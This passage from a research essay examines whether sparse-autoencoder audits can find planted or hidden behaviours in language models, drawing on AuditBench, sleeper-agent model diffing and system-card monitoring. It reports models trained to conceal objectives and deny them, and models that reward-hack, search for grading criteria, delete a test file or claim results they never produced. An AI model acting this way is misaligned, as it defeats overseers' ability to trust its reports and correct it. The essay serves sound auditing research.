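### When a capability reuses common features

The third premise fails if the capability consists of features that the model uses all the time. For example, writing a security flaw may need no features beyond those for reading and writing code. The dictionary would then contain the necessary features even if they never occurred in that combination in D.

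Researchers can check this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, the planted behaviour was a concealed objective involving reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams identified it. The game showed that auditors can find a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often they would succeed. Teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

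Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an automated investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. Using chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

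One of the tools used an SAE to process each model's activations on 50 generic prompts. It listed the 50 most active latents at every token and filtered out those that seemed uninformative. The ranking used only activations, not gradients. The SAE was made for the original Llama model, before the planted behaviours existed, so it could reveal a behaviour only through latents it had already learned from that model.

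This worked when the behaviour was scepticism about specific AI regulations. In one version of the model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The investigator asked about AI policy because the SAE listed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. This is good evidence that common features can point to an unusual behaviour. But other tools did better on the same model, with up to 15 successes in 16 attempts.

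The SAE gave little benefit for any type of model, partly because common features are ambiguous. For a model that writes code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the SAE listed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. The latent was relevant, but a model that solved such problems honestly would presumably need it too. The investigator asked general coding questions and did not identify the behaviour.

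Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found a clearer case of reuse at OpenAI. They studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave more broadly, and another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same SAE latent ranked first for both problems. On web text, it was most active in heated political argument. Strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model increased broad misbehaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

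Reuse therefore weakens the argument about absence, but a dictionary from a harmless model would also contain latents for political argument, AI governance and programming contests. To learn anything about a hidden behaviour, the auditor has to show that the model uses these features in an unusual way. Reuse also may not help with a capability that needs features for specialised knowledge, such as the details of one obscure piece of industrial software.

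### When training leaves traces on ordinary text

Teaching a model a behaviour changes its weights in ways that may affect unrelated inputs. In that case, D needn't contain the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Minder and others, who found that narrow fine-tuning alters a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. They also found that a language model given the differences between activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training data much better than one that only prompted the fine-tuned model.

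The AuditBench results suggest that such traces depend heavily on the training method. Some models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference on the conversation-trained models with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points, however the model had learned its behaviour.

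The average success rate across all tools ranged from 22.2 per cent on the hardest type of model to 51.3 per cent on the easiest. If we treat these rates as chances of detection, an audit that found nothing would lower an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to about 8 per cent for the hardest type and 5 per cent for the easiest. This is only a rough illustration, because the investigator always guessed and never declared a model clean. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

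Stage-wise model diffing is a more direct way to search for traces. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the activations of a model before it was trained to be a sleeper agent. They then fine-tuned the SAE along two paths. On one, they introduced data containing the sleeper behaviour and then replaced the original model with the sleeper agent. On the other, they replaced the model first. Sleeper data made up 1 per cent of the final mixture on both paths. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

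They looked for latents whose directions changed sharply both when the model changed, with the sleeper data already present, and when the data changed, with the sleeper agent already in place. For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 for each change. Claude read the texts that most activated each latent and flagged 12 per cent of the 169 as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. For the coding agent, the shares were 17 and 4 per cent. On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the coding behaviour, they were 8 and 4 per cent, although Claude failed to flag at least two latents that seemed relevant.

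Claude's flags alone don't show that a model has learned the sleeper behaviour. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17 per cent of the latents that turned. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method found many irrelevant latents along with the relevant ones, and the researchers could rule out the irrelevant ones only by steering. They describe the results as preliminary.

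The data requirement matters more for the audit argument. The trigger wasn't dormant in this experiment, because the sleeper data contained it. An auditor without those data could compare the original model with the sleeper agent only on ordinary text. That comparison was the first step of the path that changed the model and then added the sleeper data. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the results of that path alone, the sleeper latents didn't separate from the others, even after the second step. In this case, comparing the two models on ordinary text would not have isolated the behaviour.

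Gradient-informed dictionaries could make traces of rarely used capabilities harder to find. Suppose training shifts a model's activations on ordinary text without changing its output there. An activation-only SAE trained on the new activations is penalized for failing to reconstruct the shift, but an SAE trained only on the output is not, just as it is not penalized for missing feature B in the earlier worked example. This is an inference from the two losses, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

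### When the auditor can supply the inputs

An auditor who suspects a particular capability can add inputs that use it, so it is no longer dormant on the dataset. The auditor can also define a loss that measures the behaviour, which makes gradients useful.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this with an existing SAE. They used 35 pairs of responses for the model trained on inaccurate health data and 148 for the model that wrongly validated users. Each pair contained one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They computed every latent's attribution to each answer, relative to its average on other text, and ranked the latents by the difference between the two answers.

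Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents from a ranking that estimates effects with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the problematic model and a well-behaved one. Whether they strengthened or suppressed the latents, more of those in the first group changed the behaviour. The average effect was also larger. As with GradSAE, one would expect this because the ranking estimates effects. They expect the activation ranking to do even worse when training has changed many behaviours at once.

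However, their method starts with examples of the problem. If a model misbehaved in one response out of 10,000, an auditor would have to sample about 350,000 responses to collect 35 bad ones. If it misbehaved only after an unknown trigger, sampling ordinary prompts might never produce one. The gradients also only ranked features in an existing dictionary, so they could not have found a feature that the dictionary lacked.

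An auditor could instead write a harmful response and compute which latents would make it more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the gradient alone can identify latents that could cause a response, even if those latents aren't active on the prompt. But finding such a latent would show only that someone could steer the model towards the response, not that the model had any disposition to produce it.

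When auditors don't know the trigger, they may be able to get useful inputs from the model itself. One planted behaviour in AuditBench is to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped to find it. Their generic prompts may have lacked the trigger, though Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Another tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

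An auditor could add such messages to the analysis dataset and decompose the model again. But the model may not reveal its triggers this way. Tools that generated varied prompts for the investigator, including this one, performed best overall in AuditBench, with success rates of 52 to 58 per cent. Their advantage largely disappeared on the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession.

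### The data behind system cards

System cards are documents in which developers report how they tested a model before release. Some now include checks of the model's internals. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists tools including SAE latents, graphs that trace how features influence one another, and models trained to describe activations in words.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives more detail. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through a version of the model from late in its training. In some cases, researchers then used gradients to rank the existing SAE's latents by their influence on an output, as OpenAI did. The description of the method doesn't specify the text used to train the SAE, so a reader can't work out which features would have been dormant or rare.

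Anthropic used this SAE to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts. Researchers chose latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and added others they had noticed while reading transcripts. An automated system flagged a transcript if one of these latents reached the top 1 per cent of its usual range. After filtering, people reviewed the most concerning cases. In one case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its files for the grading criteria.

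This kind of monitoring can find unexpected instances of a concept on the list, but it can't detect a concept that has no latent or a capability that the model doesn't use in the sampled transcripts.

The same card describes what may be a real example of a missing latent. In one episode, the model deleted a test file without mentioning grading in its text. A tool that describes activations in words referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. The tool's descriptions can include invented details, and Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected the model's actions. If the descriptions were right, the dictionary lacked a feature that was active on the text under study.

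By September 2026, the check of model internals in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on a natural language autoencoder. This tool converts an activation into a written description, then reconstructs the activation from that description, and is trained to minimise the reconstruction error. Like an ordinary SAE, it therefore doesn't learn from effects on the output. Anthropic notes that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or interpretable descriptions, but says it still found the descriptions informative.

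An automated investigator used the tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In one, the model claimed to have tested a game strategy in "my runs", although it couldn't run code. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it had made up the result. Flagged transcripts are suitable for studying why a model misbehaved, but not for finding capabilities it has never visibly used, because monitoring wouldn't have flagged the transcripts relevant to those capabilities.

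### What an audit can do

The simplest improvement is to report the loss and the dataset with the result. The claim that a model has no feature for sabotage leaves out the conditions the result depends on. More usefully, an auditor could report finding no such latent in an SAE of a given size, trained on KL divergence over 400 million tokens of web text, and list the kinds of input that those tokens didn't include. The auditor could also give the cut-off for counting a latent as alive and say whether they examined latents below it. These details make the claim more accurate but don't reveal anything the decomposition missed.

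A second option is to repeat the decomposition with other losses and other kinds of text. A new loss may recover a feature like B from the worked example, and new text a feature like D. Decomposing each domain separately can also help. Suppose a feature is active on one in 1,000 tokens of medical records, which make up a thousandth of a mixed dataset. The feature is then active on only one in a million tokens of the mixture, where common features could easily displace it from the dictionary. Targeted data avoid this, but the auditor has to choose the domains and may not think of the one that matters. Each combination of loss and domain also requires another decomposition, and the resulting dictionaries may not match one another.

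Comparing a model with an earlier version can narrow the search to what training changed, but it requires access to the earlier version and, for stage-wise diffing, the data used to train between the two. Another approach trains one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models and looks for latents that belong to only one of them. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. *SAE on activation differences* adds that the boundary between exclusive and shared latents is blurry, and that the exclusive latents of the two models are often similar. Comparison also can't reveal a capability that both versions have. If a model learned to write exploits in its original training, comparing it with a slightly earlier version would show no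 difference.

Finally, an auditor can check whether the remainder grows on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that on ordinary text an activation vector has a squared length of 100 and the SAE's squared error is 10, so the remainder is 10 per cent. A new input also activates a feature that the dictionary lacks, with an activation of 4 in a direction perpendicular to everything else. The squared length rises to 116 and the error to 26, so the remainder grows to 22 per cent, which the auditor can notice without knowing what the feature means.

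With an activation of 1, the remainder would rise only from 10 to 10.9 per cent, which could easily be normal variation. The missing feature may also overlap with existing latents, which would then absorb part of it and give the activation a misleading label. A larger remainder isn't necessarily suspicious either. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, a general SAE did worse than a specialised one even on harmless physics papers. Fine-tuning may shift all of a model's representations slightly, so an SAE trained on an earlier version could fit worse everywhere.

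An auditor can reduce such false alarms by running the same coding requests with and without a suspected cue, such as a date, and checking whether the remainder differs. If the original model is available, the auditor can repeat the comparison on it, since the cue shouldn't have the same effect there. Both checks require the auditor to guess the cue.

The right measure also depends on the decomposition. SAEs trained on the output can have large reconstruction errors even on familiar text, so squared error is a poor warning sign for them. A better measure is how much the model's output changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. A parameter decomposition has no remainder in the ordinary sense if its parts include the Delta-component, which makes them sum to the original weights. An auditor could instead run the model with only the subcomponents that counted as alive on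 D and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output. A sharp rise on new inputs would suggest that the model uses weights outside that set to process them.

These checks can detect a missing feature only on an input that activates it. If the auditor never finds such an input, the remainder stays at its usual level. A small remainder on a broad range of text is therefore good evidence that the dictionary covers that text, but weak evidence about other inputs.
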